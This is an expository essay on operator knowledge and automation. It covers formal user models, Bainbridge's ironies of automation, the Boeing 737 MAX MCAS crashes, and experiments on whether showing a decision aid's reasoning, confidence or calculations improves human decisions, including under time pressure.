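Here *A*<sub>c</sub> is the set of commands available at that moment and *A*<sub>o</sub> is the set of events the operator might observe. The commands in the user model must match the machine's exactly. The user model may include observations that never come, but the machine must never produce one that the model leaves out. A driver who expects an upshift that doesn't happen can keep waiting, but an upshift the manual had ruled out would leave the driver unable to predict what the transmission would do next.

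Full control is a demanding standard because it requires that the operator be able to use every function of the machine. If the manual told drivers never to push the lever up from low-3, they would always know which level they were in, but they could no longer shift directly from low to high. Combéfis and Pecheur accept that a model for tracking only the mode is sometimes enough. So the least an operator must know depends partly on how much of the machine they need to use.

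The least an operator must know also depends on the interface. To use the five-state model, a driver has to count upshifts by ear. If a dashboard light came on in low-3, the driver could check it before pushing the lever instead of counting.

### From air conditioners to autopilots

Combéfis and Pecheur also tried their method on a household air conditioner, which they modelled from its user manual. The machine had 154 states and the smallest full-control model had 27. The user could ignore the fan speed, the air direction and whether the machine was cooling at that moment. But they had to know the temperature setting, because the "up" button wasn't available at the highest setting, nor the "down" button at the lowest.

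If the designers had treated those buttons as always available but without effect at the limits, the user could have ignored the temperature as well, and the air conditioner would have behaved almost the same way. A small design decision can therefore reduce what operators must know, which is usually easier than teaching all of them the extra detail.

*State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions* (Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur, 2014) reports a more realistic test, using a NASA model that describes the Boeing 777 autopilot's behaviour in 38 tables of logic. One part of the model had 7,680 states and 66,242 transitions, while the smallest user model had 25 states and 180 transitions. In the part that controls airspeed, the analysis also found a sequence of events after which a pilot could be wrong about the autopilot's mode.

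The reductions are impressive, but the method couldn't handle the whole autopilot because many of its variables can take a large range of values, and the number of combinations grew too quickly. The researchers had to analyse it in parts and simplify the numbers. A pilot has to operate all the parts together, and we can't infer much about how many states the whole would need from the 25 needed for one part.

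### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation can be no more accurate than the description of the machine it is based on. Engineers can list the states of a gearbox, but nobody can write a comparable list for a neural network.

The air traffic controller's conflict aid would cause trouble even if its developers could describe it completely. Its screen has only a few states: no conflict, proposal waiting, and turn transmitted. The aid has no weather data, so it goes through the same states whether or not there is a storm. A user model that covered those states would pass every check, and the controller could still accept the turn into the thunderstorm. The analysis would reveal the problem only if the task description included storms, and anyone who thought to include them would probably already know about the risk.

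The method also assumes an operator who never forgets or misses anything. Combéfis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model a distracted operator who misses an observation. In the transmission example, a driver who misses a single upshift believes the vehicle is in low-2 when it is in low-3, pushes the lever, and ends up in high instead of medium. In *Learning Safe Interactions and Full-Control*, Maudoux, Pecheur and Combéfis describe full-control models as the understanding that perfect operators should reach, and point out that the concept doesn't explain how operators reach it.

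The number of states is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. Five states that the driver has to track by ear may be harder to follow than ten on a clear display, especially in heavy traffic. The calculation gives a minimum for someone who has enough time and attention and whose machine is working as described.

### Knowledge for the unexpected

Machines also break, often in ways that nobody described. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that this makes operators' knowledge more important as automation improves. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator of a highly automated chemical plant may have little to do for months, and then need more skill than the average operator to take over when something goes wrong that the automation can't handle.

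Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial plant operators, distinguished three kinds of behaviour that help explain what the operator is missing.

- Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly and without conscious control, like steering a car along a familiar road.
- Rule-based behaviour applies a stored rule to a situation that the person recognises. "If I hear two upshifts in low, pushing the lever up will take me to high" is a rule of this kind.
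- Knowledge-based behaviour is for situations where no rule fits. The person has to work out what is happening from an understanding of how the system functions, and test possible actions in their head before trying them.

A formal user model mostly supports the rule-based kind. The driver can learn from it what the lever does in every listed state, but not what to do if the gearbox starts to slip. The driver would need some idea of what a gearbox is for and how it works to handle that.

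An operator can use an instrument reading as a trigger for a rule or as evidence to reason from, and it is hard to switch between the two. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, a stuck valve was letting cooling water escape, but an instrument showed a high water level in one part of the system. Frederick, one of the operators, told Congress he had taken this to mean there was too much water. He had interpreted the gauge using the emergency procedures, which covered only the accidents that designers had anticipated. His colleague Faust said they had been trying to find the right procedure for what was happening, but nobody had written one.

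Bainbridge similarly argues that procedures can't cover every possibility, so the operator has to fill in the gaps. She finds it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

Bainbridge gives two reasons why teaching operators how the process works is harder than it sounds. First, people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and operators of reliable systems rarely do. Second, people develop this kind of knowledge by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked, so operators who only hear the theory in a classroom will probably understand little of it and remember less. She suspected that the automated plants of her time worked as well as they did because former manual operators were supervising them, and that the next generation wouldn't have the same skills.

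Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so Bainbridge recommends teaching operators general strategies and giving them practice with rare events that the trainer knows about but they don't. She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the largest investment in training.

Bainbridge doesn't claim that deeper knowledge would let operators deal with everything. Manual operators of her time sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over without warning hasn't had that time and can act only on minimal information, however well they know the plant. If a failure develops within a few seconds, Bainbridge wants a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thinks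 they shouldn't build the plant. For slightly slower failures, operators may be able to gain time to reason by first using responses they have practised until they no longer have to think about them.

Her paper is an argument supported by a few studies, mostly of process plants, and it doesn't measure how much knowledge helps. She also doesn't endorse training as a cure for every weakness in design. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies her idea that a solution can make the problem worse to the human factors profession's own reliance on training, procedures, design and automation.

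Bainbridge and the formal analysts are answering different questions. A calculated user model covers what the designers specified, but operators need process knowledge to handle situations the designers left out. Designers can't always tell which one a pilot will need.

### What Boeing left out of the manual

The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. To meet the certification rules on handling, Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor on the side of the nose measured a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down. It worked only with the flaps up and the autopilot off. The aircraft had two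 of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

Boeing didn't describe MCAS in the pilots' manual. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House of Representatives' transportation committee, explains how this happened. In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the manual and the training, because pilots would encounter it only far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed. According to the report, the FAA officials responsible for training didn't know that Boeing was extending MCAS to lower speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of the original 0.6.

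The committee also found a commercial motive. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to move to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required the training.

Leaving MCAS out could also look like a sensible simplification. Pilots already had a procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which ended with using two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. The same switches would stop MCAS if it failed. In the formal method's terms, Boeing had merged two states because they required the same response.

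But the two states behaved differently. The runaway procedure described a stabiliser that moved continuously, whereas MCAS moved it for up to about ten seconds, stopped when the pilot used the electric trim switches on the control column, and started again five seconds later if the sensor still gave a high reading. Pilots of earlier 737s had also learned that pulling back on the column would stop the stabiliser from pushing the nose down. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled this protection whenever MCAS was active. The old user model therefore left out something the aircraft could do, and included a way to stop it that no longer worked. Degani and Heymann's check would have flagged a blocking state and an augmenting state if the description of the machine had included MCAS.

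Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to deal with a failure. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed its assumptions in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement, pull against it, trim it out immediately and, if necessary, carry out the procedure from memory. It expected them to react within about four seconds. Boeing tested this by moving the stabiliser in a simulator, but it didn't simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement or the other warnings that sensor would set off.

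### What the crews faced

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Denpasar, Indonesia, with a newly fitted sensor that read 21 degrees too high. The control column shook to warn of a stall, and the captain's and first officer's instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. MCAS then began to push the nose down. The crew had never heard of it, but they used the cutout switches, trimmed by hand with the wheel beside their seats and landed in Jakarta. They also had a third pilot travelling in the cockpit. The maintenance log they left for the next crew didn't mention the shaking column or the switches.

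The next morning the same aircraft took off as Lion Air flight 610, with the same fault. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with the trim switches while the crew dealt with the conflicting instruments and talked to air traffic control. He then handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too short to undo MCAS's movements. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea about 11 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

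Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, listed nine contributing factors in its final report (2019). It found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots' responses were consistent with industry guidance but wrong, and that the lack of information about MCAS had made it harder for the crew to respond. It also criticised the reliance on one sensor, the miscalibrated replacement sensor, the incomplete maintenance log, and the crew's handling of the aircraft and procedures. The alert for disagreement between the two sensors wasn't working on this aircraft.

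It is difficult to blame the Lion Air crash on ignorance of MCAS alone, because another Lion Air crew who didn't know about it landed safely. A description of MCAS might have saved the crew that crashed by telling them that trimming would pause it only briefly and that it would keep moving the stabilizer until they used the cutout switches. But an extra person with time to watch and think may have helped at least as much.

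### The second crash

On 6 November 2018, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin for pilots, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. They described the symptoms of a faulty sensor, including repeated nose-down movement, and told pilots to follow the runaway stabiliser procedure. They also said pilots could use electric trim to relieve the force on the column before switching off the trim motor. MCAS was not named in either document, but Boeing named it in a message to airlines a few days later.

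In an analysis from that December, which the House committee made public, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software.

On 10 March 2019, the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa. The control column began to shake and the instruments gave conflicting readings. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down twice. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the first officer called for the cutout switches, as the bulletin's central instruction required, about 35 seconds after the first push, and the captain agreed.

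But when the crew switched off the motor, the stabiliser was still well out of position and the engines were at take-off thrust. As the speed rose above the aircraft's limit, the force of the air on the tail made the hand wheel too hard to turn. The flight data imply that the crew then switched the motor back on. They made two brief trim inputs, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again. The aircraft dived into the ground six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

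The investigating bodies disagree about how closely to examine the crew's performance. The final report (2022) from Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau gave the repeated MCAS commands as the probable cause and attributed the sensor failure to an electrical fault from production. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was central but objected that the report said too little about the crew's performance. It said the crew could have recovered the aircraft with the procedures available at the time, and that the airline hadn't made sure its pilots were prepared to use them. France's BEA also wanted more analysis of the crew's actions, especially before MCAS first activated, when they left the thrust high. Both the NTSB and the BEA thought that an object, probably a bird, had broken the sensor.

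None of these bodies was entirely detached. The NTSB represented the country that had designed and certified the aircraft, and the Ethiopian bureau was investigating its own national airline. But their accounts of the crew can be reconciled, because a recovery may have been possible even if few crews would have managed it in the same conditions. The NTSB's 2019 review had faulted Boeing for ignoring how several simultaneous alerts affect pilots' responses. It recommended better methods for testing assumptions about those responses, and displays that help pilots work out which failure to deal with first.

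The bulletin was correct and the Ethiopian crew recalled its main instruction, but this wasn't enough to prevent the crash. They also had to trim the aircraft before using the switches and reduce thrust in time, with the column shaking and the ground a few thousand feet below. The bulletin gave the advice to trim first as a note, but on this flight it may have mattered as much as the switches. It is unclear how well the crew knew the bulletin, so the crash can't show that knowing about MCAS was useless.

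When the FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020, it relied on new software rather than a longer bulletin. The software compares both sensors, pushes the nose down only once for each high reading, and never moves the stabiliser so far that the pilot can't counter it by pulling on the column. With these changes, pilots no longer need most of the knowledge the two crews would have needed. They now learn about MCAS anyway, and the FAA requires them to practise in a simulator before they fly the aircraft.

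## Does showing the system's reasoning improve decisions?

Besides explaining a system through training and manuals, designers can put its reasoning on the screen, where operators can read it while they decide. In a series of experiments with a simulated military task, psychologists at the University of Western Australia have tested whether this improves decisions. In most of the experiments, participants had between 24 seconds and a minute for each decision, usually needed less than 20 seconds, and had nothing else to do. The results therefore give a baseline for the effect of transparency without severe time pressure or other work.

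### The uninhabited-vehicle task

In each mission, the participant chooses which of two uninhabited vehicles to send to a search area. A map shows how long each vehicle will take to arrive, how easily others could discover it, and how much fuel it will use. Lower numbers are better for all three. Each factor has a percentage weight that changes from mission to mission. If the weights are 80, 10 and 10, the participant needs to compare little more than one pair of numbers. The choice is harder with weights of 45, 45 and 10, because two factors matter equally.

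The map also has four symbols for conditions such as rain or traffic. A symbol on a vehicle's path changes one of that vehicle's numbers by the amount printed beside the symbol. Participants can ignore symbols that aren't on a path.

A decision aid called the Recommender does the same calculation and presents its choice as Plan A. The participant either accepts Plan A or chooses the other vehicle, Plan B. The Recommender was right on 80% of missions in the 2025 experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, and its accuracy has ranged from 65% to 90% in other versions of the task. When it is wrong, it has overlooked a relevant condition, added the wrong amount for one, or both.

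The low-transparency screen has a table with a row for each of the three capabilities, with taller rows for those the Recommender ranks as more important. It doesn't show how the Recommender scored the vehicles. On the high-transparency screen, the table also names the better vehicle for each capability, and three bar charts show the scores the Recommender calculated. Symbols above each bar show the conditions included in the calculation, along with the amount added or subtracted for each.

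Suppose that arrival time counts for 80% and the vehicles are equal in everything else. Vehicle 1 would take 20 minutes in dry weather, but rain on its path raises that to 28. Vehicle 2 would take 24 minutes, so it is the right choice. The Recommender doesn't account for the rain and proposes vehicle 1.

With the low-transparency screen, the participant can find the mistake only by doing the calculation. With the high-transparency screen, an attentive participant can see that the map has a rain symbol on vehicle 1's path and the chart has none above vehicle 1's bar. If the Recommender had accounted for the rain but added only 2 minutes, the symbol would appear above the bar, and the participant would have to spot that the chart shows 2 minutes where the map shows 8.

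Some mistakes don't make the recommendation wrong. If the rain added only 3 minutes, vehicle 1 would still arrive first, so the recommendation would be right even though the chart was wrong. The researchers included missions like this so that participants couldn't just reject the advice whenever they saw an error.

The missing rain symbol is like the weather data missing from the air traffic controller's conflict aid. The participants had an easier job than the controller, though, because the chart had a fixed place where the symbol should have been.

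### More good advice accepted, no more bad advice caught

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave 131 students 100 missions with each screen. The Recommender was right on 75% of missions. The students had up to 25 seconds per mission and learned after each one whether they and the Recommender had been right.

| Measure | Low transparency | High transparency |
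|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 86% | 91% |
| Correct rejection rate | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Bias (*c*; negative means leaning toward agreement) | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in correct rejections. Participants also trusted the Recommender slightly more with the high-transparency screen and found it more usable.

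In 100 missions, the Recommender gave 75 right and 25 wrong recommendations. Participants accepted almost four more of the right ones with the high-transparency screen than with the other screen. They accepted about seven of the wrong ones with either screen.

The improvement was useful but not large. Participants chose the right vehicle on 83% of 20 practice missions without any advice, and later did about as well with advice and the low-transparency screen. With the high-transparency screen, they chose correctly on between 86% and 87% of missions. Because the practice came first, they might have improved by the later missions even without the Recommender.

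It may seem strange that participants became better at telling right advice from wrong without rejecting more of the wrong advice. The reason is that they also became more inclined to agree. Rearranging the formulas for *d′* and *c* shows how the two changes combine:

z(hit rate) = *d′*/2 − *c*

z(false alarm rate) = −*d′*/2 − *c*

Someone with the average sensitivity and bias from the low-transparency missions would reject about 74% of wrong advice. If sensitivity rose to the high-transparency average and bias stayed the same, that person would reject about 80%. If bias also moved to the high-transparency average, which is a stronger lean toward agreeing, the figure would fall to 75%. The change in bias therefore cancelled most of the improvement. These figures differ slightly from the observed rates because they are calculated from group averages.

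This matters for safety because accepting bad advice often does more harm than rejecting good advice. If the results carried over to the controller, who could now see the aid's reasoning, the controller would refuse fewer sensible turns but accept about as many turns toward storms. The students caught no fewer errors when they saw the reasoning, so these results don't justify hiding it. But a manufacturer couldn't use them to claim that the display protects against the aid's mistakes.

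### Six experiments combined

One experiment might have missed a small improvement in correct rejections. Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) combined six of their group's experiments that compared low and high transparency in this task. Their statistical model gave more weight to experiments with more precise results and allowed the true effect to vary between experiments.

On average, high transparency improved hit rates and sensitivity. It also sped up correct decisions, lowered workload, and raised ratings of trust and usability. It didn't improve correct rejection rates, and it increased the bias toward agreeing with the system.

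Two of the six were new experiments, which also let participants choose their own level of transparency. Neither found a significant overall gain in sensitivity. In one, missions with low and high transparency came in random order, and the researchers suspect that the constant switching kept participants from developing a strategy. In the other, participants using the high-transparency screen in the last block of 50 missions were better at telling right advice from wrong than those using the low-transparency screen. There was no such difference in the first block, so people may need practice before the extra information helps.

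Because the group included these disappointing results, the combined estimate is more credible than one based only on successes. But all six experiments come from one laboratory and use one family of tasks, so the analysis mainly shows that the pattern is repeatable with those tasks in that laboratory. Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) also mention a less favourable experiment on managing uninhabited vehicles (Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), in which more transparency led to fewer correct rejections and lower sensitivity.

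### Confidence labels

A system could also just show the operator its confidence level. In the 2024 experiment, 67 of the 131 students saw every recommendation labelled as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. Their training explained that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence. The labels were accurate. In each block of 100 missions, the Recommender was right on 45 of the 50 labelled "highly" confident and 30 of the 50 labelled "somewhat" confident.

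Students who saw the labels paid attention to them but did no better overall than students who didn't see them. They weren't faster, and they didn't report less workload.

| Measure | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 87% | 91% |
| Correct rejection rate | 74% | 64% |
| Time for a correct decision | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |

The labels changed how willing students were to agree with the advice, but not how well they could tell right advice from wrong. Because both labels appeared equally often, their effects roughly cancelled out. The researchers had hoped that the lower label would prompt students to check the bar charts for mistakes, and so help most with the high-transparency screen, but they found no sign of this.

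Even "somewhat confident" advice was right more often than not, so a student who went by the label alone should always have accepted it. The label could help only by showing which advice to check. McGuirl and Sarter had found a benefit in an earlier study of pilots' decisions about in-flight icing. Their aid, however, was right in only 25% of low-confidence cases, against 89% of high-confidence ones, so rejecting low-confidence advice was a good strategy. Some pilots rejected all of it, including the advice that was right.

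Confidence labels also don't show when the system lacks relevant data, as with the controller's storm. In the experiment, students caught the fewest errors when the Recommender's confidence was high. The 64% figure is rough because each student saw only ten such errors, but Tatasciore and colleagues warn of the same danger.

### Do people check the reasoning they see?

Showing a system's reasoning helps people catch errors only if they compare that reasoning with the situation. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) directly measured whether participants checked the system's advice. Their participants also assigned uninhabited vehicles to missions. They could verify the advice with a calculator, but they paid a financial penalty for using it.

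Participants with the more transparent aid checked less, and their decisions were no more accurate. Loft and colleagues see the reduced checking as a benefit, because accuracy didn't suffer and people needed less time. That is reasonable if the display lets people check the advice with less effort. But unlike a calculator, the display isn't independent of the aid. It shows the aid's own account of its reasoning, so it can contain the same mistake as the advice.

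When more money depended on a decision, participants checked more often and were more likely to reject wrong advice, but they also reported a higher workload. Tatasciore and colleagues used a similar incentive in one of their 2025 experiments and found no effect on accuracy, so it is unclear how reliable the benefit of higher stakes is.

People may also check less when the aid has a good record. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 participants a Recommender that was reliable on either 65% or 90% of missions. They compared a medium-transparency screen, which showed the final scores, with a high-transparency screen that also showed how the Recommender arrived at them. Participants had to choose a vehicle and say whether the Recommender's information was accurate, and an accepted recommendation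 counted as a hit only if both answers were right.

Participants had lower hit rates with the less reliable Recommender when transparency was medium, but not when it was high. Seeing the calculation apparently helped them recognise good advice from an aid they had reason to doubt.

High transparency didn't similarly protect participants from trusting a good aid too much. Participants with the high-transparency screen rejected 76% of wrong advice from the less reliable Recommender, but only 65% from the more reliable one. The evidence for this drop is weaker than for the effect on hits, because the reliable Recommender gave inaccurate information on only 12 of 120 missions, and the overall statistical test found no clear interaction between reliability and transparency. Still, the drop is consistent with people ceasing to examine an aid that is nearly always right.

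Reminding people to be careful doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) describes an experiment in which some participants were told to take their time and check the displayed information carefully whenever their trust in the Recommender was inappropriate. This feedback didn't make their use of the advice more accurate, but higher transparency did.

### The same information without a recommendation

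People may neglect the reasoning because they also see a ready-made answer. If so, designers could show the analysis without the recommendation. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested this with 142 students. One group saw only the basic map and weights, another also saw the Recommender's final scores, and a third saw the full calculation. Every student completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. The recommendations were right 82.5% of the time.

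Students judged the accuracy of the information slightly better without a recommendation (94% against 93%), but they chose the right vehicle less often (on 85% of missions against 89%). The extra information significantly improved their choices only when it came with a recommendation. The difference between the two conditions was too small to establish that information works better with a recommendation, but there was no evidence that it works better alone.

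Gegoff and colleagues found that the high-transparency screen had no significant benefit for students who had no recommendation. This suggests that the screen's benefit across the series of experiments doesn't come only from doing much of the arithmetic for participants, which could improve decisions without helping anyone understand the advice. If the arithmetic were the full explanation, the screen should have helped the students without a recommendation too.

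The experiment adds a warning about speed and workload as well. These averages cover missions with and without recommendations.

| Measure | No extra information | Final scores only | Full calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a correct decision | 14.2 seconds | 19.9 seconds | 15.7 seconds |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 51.3 | 59.3 | 52.9 |

Students who saw the full calculation decided faster than those who saw only the final scores, but students who saw no extra information were faster than the other two groups combined. Whether transparency saves time therefore depends on what it is compared with. A partial explanation can be the worst option, probably because someone who sees only a final score has to redo the sum to check it, while someone who sees the steps can compare them with the map one by one.

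### Results from other tasks

Results from outside this laboratory are broadly favourable to transparency, though less consistent. The systematic review by van de Merwe and colleagues covers 17 experiments in safety-critical fields, more than half of them military. Participants responded to the automation's proposals in six experiments, supervised it and intervened when necessary in five, and only monitored it in the other six. Transparency usually helped those who responded to proposals or supervised, and it rarely increased their workload. The benefits were unclear for those who only monitored.

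The review's findings on catching errors are more favorable than the Australian results. It reports that in three experiments, greater transparency helped participants both accept right proposals and reject wrong ones. For two of them, however, its detailed account mentions only a higher share of correct decisions, which could come entirely from accepting more good advice. In another experiment, participants acted as air traffic controllers and judged advisories for resolving conflicts, much like the controller with the aid. They had fewer losses of separation when the advisories were more transparent.

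The review doesn't give an average effect because many of the experiments reported too few statistics, but a later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues (2023) does. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that the meta-analysis found a large benefit of transparency for accuracy and a medium one for speed, along with better situation awareness and more dependence on the automation. The greater dependence fits the bias toward agreeing in the vehicle task.

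These averages are hard to turn into design advice because researchers use "transparency" to mean very different things. Sargent and colleagues included displays of the raw data behind the advice, the aid's ratings of its own confidence, and instructions about its algorithms. In the vehicle task, bar charts had an overall benefit but confidence labels did not, so a designer who knew only that transparency has a large average effect might still choose the labels.

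The high-transparency screen adds both the Recommender's reasoning and the projected effects of conditions such as rain, so comparing it with the low-transparency screen can't show which of them helped.

### Do the results apply to professionals?

Most participants in this research were not professionals. Twelve of the 17 experiments in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues relied on people without relevant expertise, often students. The students in the vehicle task had about 40 minutes of instruction and 20 practice missions, and many were still improving when the experiment ended. An experienced operator might check a display more efficiently or know where to look. But years of working with a reliable system might also make an operator less inclined to check.

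The most realistic tests come from the nuclear industry. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a simulator of a complete power plant control room. The first two made the automation of individual components more visible, including controllers and protection systems that act without the operator's involvement. The displays showed automatic activity next to the component concerned, and some crews also heard spoken messages.

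According to the review, these changes helped operators respond faster, detect more deviations and achieve more of their goals, and operators found the tasks less demanding. In the second experiment, they also reported better situation awareness, but only when the spoken messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures, such as starting up a cold reactor, while the crew monitored it and intervened if necessary. Separate displays showed its past and current actions. Transparency had no effect on situation awareness, workload or goal achievement, and operators with the extra displays detected fewer deviations and verified less information. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the displays drew attention away from the plant, or that operators couldn't follow both the plant and the automation. Skraaning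 and Jamieson advise caution about applying the transparency principle to automation that acts as an agent. The third experiment changed both the kind of automation and where its activity appeared, so we can't tell which change caused these results.

The first two experiments show that transparency benefits professionals as well as students. They don't show whether it helps professionals catch more bad advice, because the crews were supervising automation rather than accepting or rejecting recommendations. The review includes a more relevant study, in which airline pilots worked as ground operators and judged an automated planner's proposals for diverting aircraft. The pilots verified the proposals less when the planner was more transparent, as Loft's participants did.

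The artificial task probably makes people look better at catching errors than they would be at work. The students knew that they were judging an imperfect aid, had only one alternative to choose, and received feedback after each mission. In the 2024 experiment, they saw a wrong recommendation about once every four missions. The controller's aid, with its invented error rate of 1.1%, would make an unsafe proposal about once in 93 conflicts, and the controller would get no feedback after each turn on whether the advice had been sound. Even the students accepted more than a quarter of the wrong advice when they could see the calculation, so a manufacturer has little reason to assume that a busy controller would accept less.

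## What changes when there are only seconds to decide?

Participants in the vehicle task usually had more time than they used, but the controller may have too little. If the alert comes late, the controller might have twenty seconds for a check that takes a minute, and could approve the turn toward the storm without noticing the storm. A controller who glances at the proposal and misreads the traffic may also refuse a good turn, and then has even less time to find another. So it isn't obvious that a rushed operator should check the advice at all.

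### When checking pays

In the simplest case, there are two options, one of them is right, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The aid's advice is right with probability *p*. An operator who checks the advice rejects it with probability *d* when it is wrong and with probability *f* when it is right. In the terms used earlier, *d* is the correct rejection rate (not the sensitivity measure *d′*) and *f* is 1 minus the hit rate.

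An operator who always follows the advice is right with probability *p*. An operator who checks is right with probability

*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*d*

Here *p*(1 − *f*) is the right advice that survives the check, and (1 − *p*)*d* is the wrong advice that the operator catches. Subtracting *p* gives what the check adds, which is (1 − *p*)*d* − *pf*. Checking therefore pays only if

(1 − *p*)*d* > *pf*

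The figures in the table are illustrative. The aid gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| Strategy | *d* | *f* | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice caught | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Full check | 0.8 | 0.1 | 72 | 16 | 0.88 |
| Hurried check | 0.4 | 0.2 | 64 | 8 | 0.72 |

The hurried operator rejects 40% of wrong advice and 20% of right advice, which is better than guessing. But right advice is four times as common as wrong advice, so for every 100 pieces of advice, the operator catches 8 errors and creates 16 new ones.

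Dividing both sides by *f*(1 − *p*) gives *d*/*f* > *p*/(1 − *p*), so checking is harder to justify when the aid is more accurate, at least when both mistakes are equally serious. If the aid is right half the time, any check that beats guessing is worth making. If it is right 80% of the time, the operator has to be more than four times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. At 95%, the operator has to be more than nineteen times as likely. The full check in the table has a ratio of eight, so it is no longer worth making once the aid is right more than about 89% of the time.

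They rarely do. If accepting wrong advice costs *A* and rejecting right advice costs *R*, checking pays when

(1 − *p*)*dA* > *pfR*

For the hurried check at *p* = 0.8, *A* therefore has to be more than twice *R*. In the invented example from before, the controller's aid makes unsafe proposals in 0.5% of conflicts between level aircraft and 12% of those where an aircraft is climbing or descending. With the same hurried check, *A* has to be about 100 times *R* in the level case but only 3.7 times *R* in the climbing or descending case. An unsafe turn might well be 100 times as bad as a needless refusal, which would roughly meet the first threshold and far exceed the second. A controller who knows that the aid is weaker when aircraft are climbing or descending can save the few available seconds for those conflicts, where a glance is most likely to help.

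The calculation overstates the benefit of checking because it assumes, like the vehicle task, that rejecting wrong advice leaves only the right option, and because it ignores delay. If B has to start turning within twenty seconds, a check that takes twenty-five is useless even if its conclusion is correct. Operators in a hurry can't estimate their own *d* and *f*, so the people who design the job would have to measure them beforehand.

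### What an explanation costs in seconds

An explanation is useful under time pressure if it improves *d* or *f* within the time available, but reading it uses some of that time. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) gives an idea of how much, from an experiment without time pressure. Participants made a decision, saw an AI's suggestion, and then decided again. The second decision took 1.9 times as long when the system highlighted the features that had mattered most as when it gave no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart of the same information, and 4.0 times as long with a text. At these ratios, someone who needs three seconds to consider a suggestion without an explanation would need twelve with the text.

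Participants also took about half as long when the AI agreed with their first decision as when it disagreed. That is sensible if agreement is good evidence that the decision is right, but it means that people give the least attention to errors they share with the AI.

An explanation that replaces some of the operator's work may save time instead, as the detailed screen did in the 2024 vehicle experiment.

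### Twelve seconds instead of twenty-five

*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2024) is the most direct test of whether transparency helps hurried operators, and it comes from the same laboratory as the vehicle experiments. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject the aid's choice of vehicle. The 12-second limit is a real constraint because correct decisions took about that long on average in the other 2024 experiment.

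With the shorter limit, participants used the advice less accurately and reported more workload. Higher transparency improved accuracy and raised ratings of trust and usability, but it did not reduce the harm done by time pressure. Tatasciore and Loft conclude that time pressure can affect how people process the extra information.

Explanations can fail to offset the effect of time pressure and still help people in a hurry. In an invented example, people with 25 seconds to decide choose correctly on 80% of missions with a plain screen and 85% with a detailed one. With 12 seconds, the figures are 70% and 75%. The shorter limit lowers accuracy by ten percentage points with either screen, so the detailed screen gives no protection against time pressure. But it still raises accuracy by five points at both speeds, and removing it would lower hurried operators' accuracy from 75% to 70%.

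In this example, there is no interaction between transparency and time pressure, meaning that the benefit of transparency is the same at both speeds. In a real experiment, failing to find an interaction doesn't prove that the benefits are equal. The margin of error for the difference between two effects is typically about twice as large as for their average, so an experiment can show that transparency helps overall without showing whether it helps somewhat less at 12 seconds. Tatasciore and Loft's result is consistent with either an equal benefit or a smaller one under time pressure.

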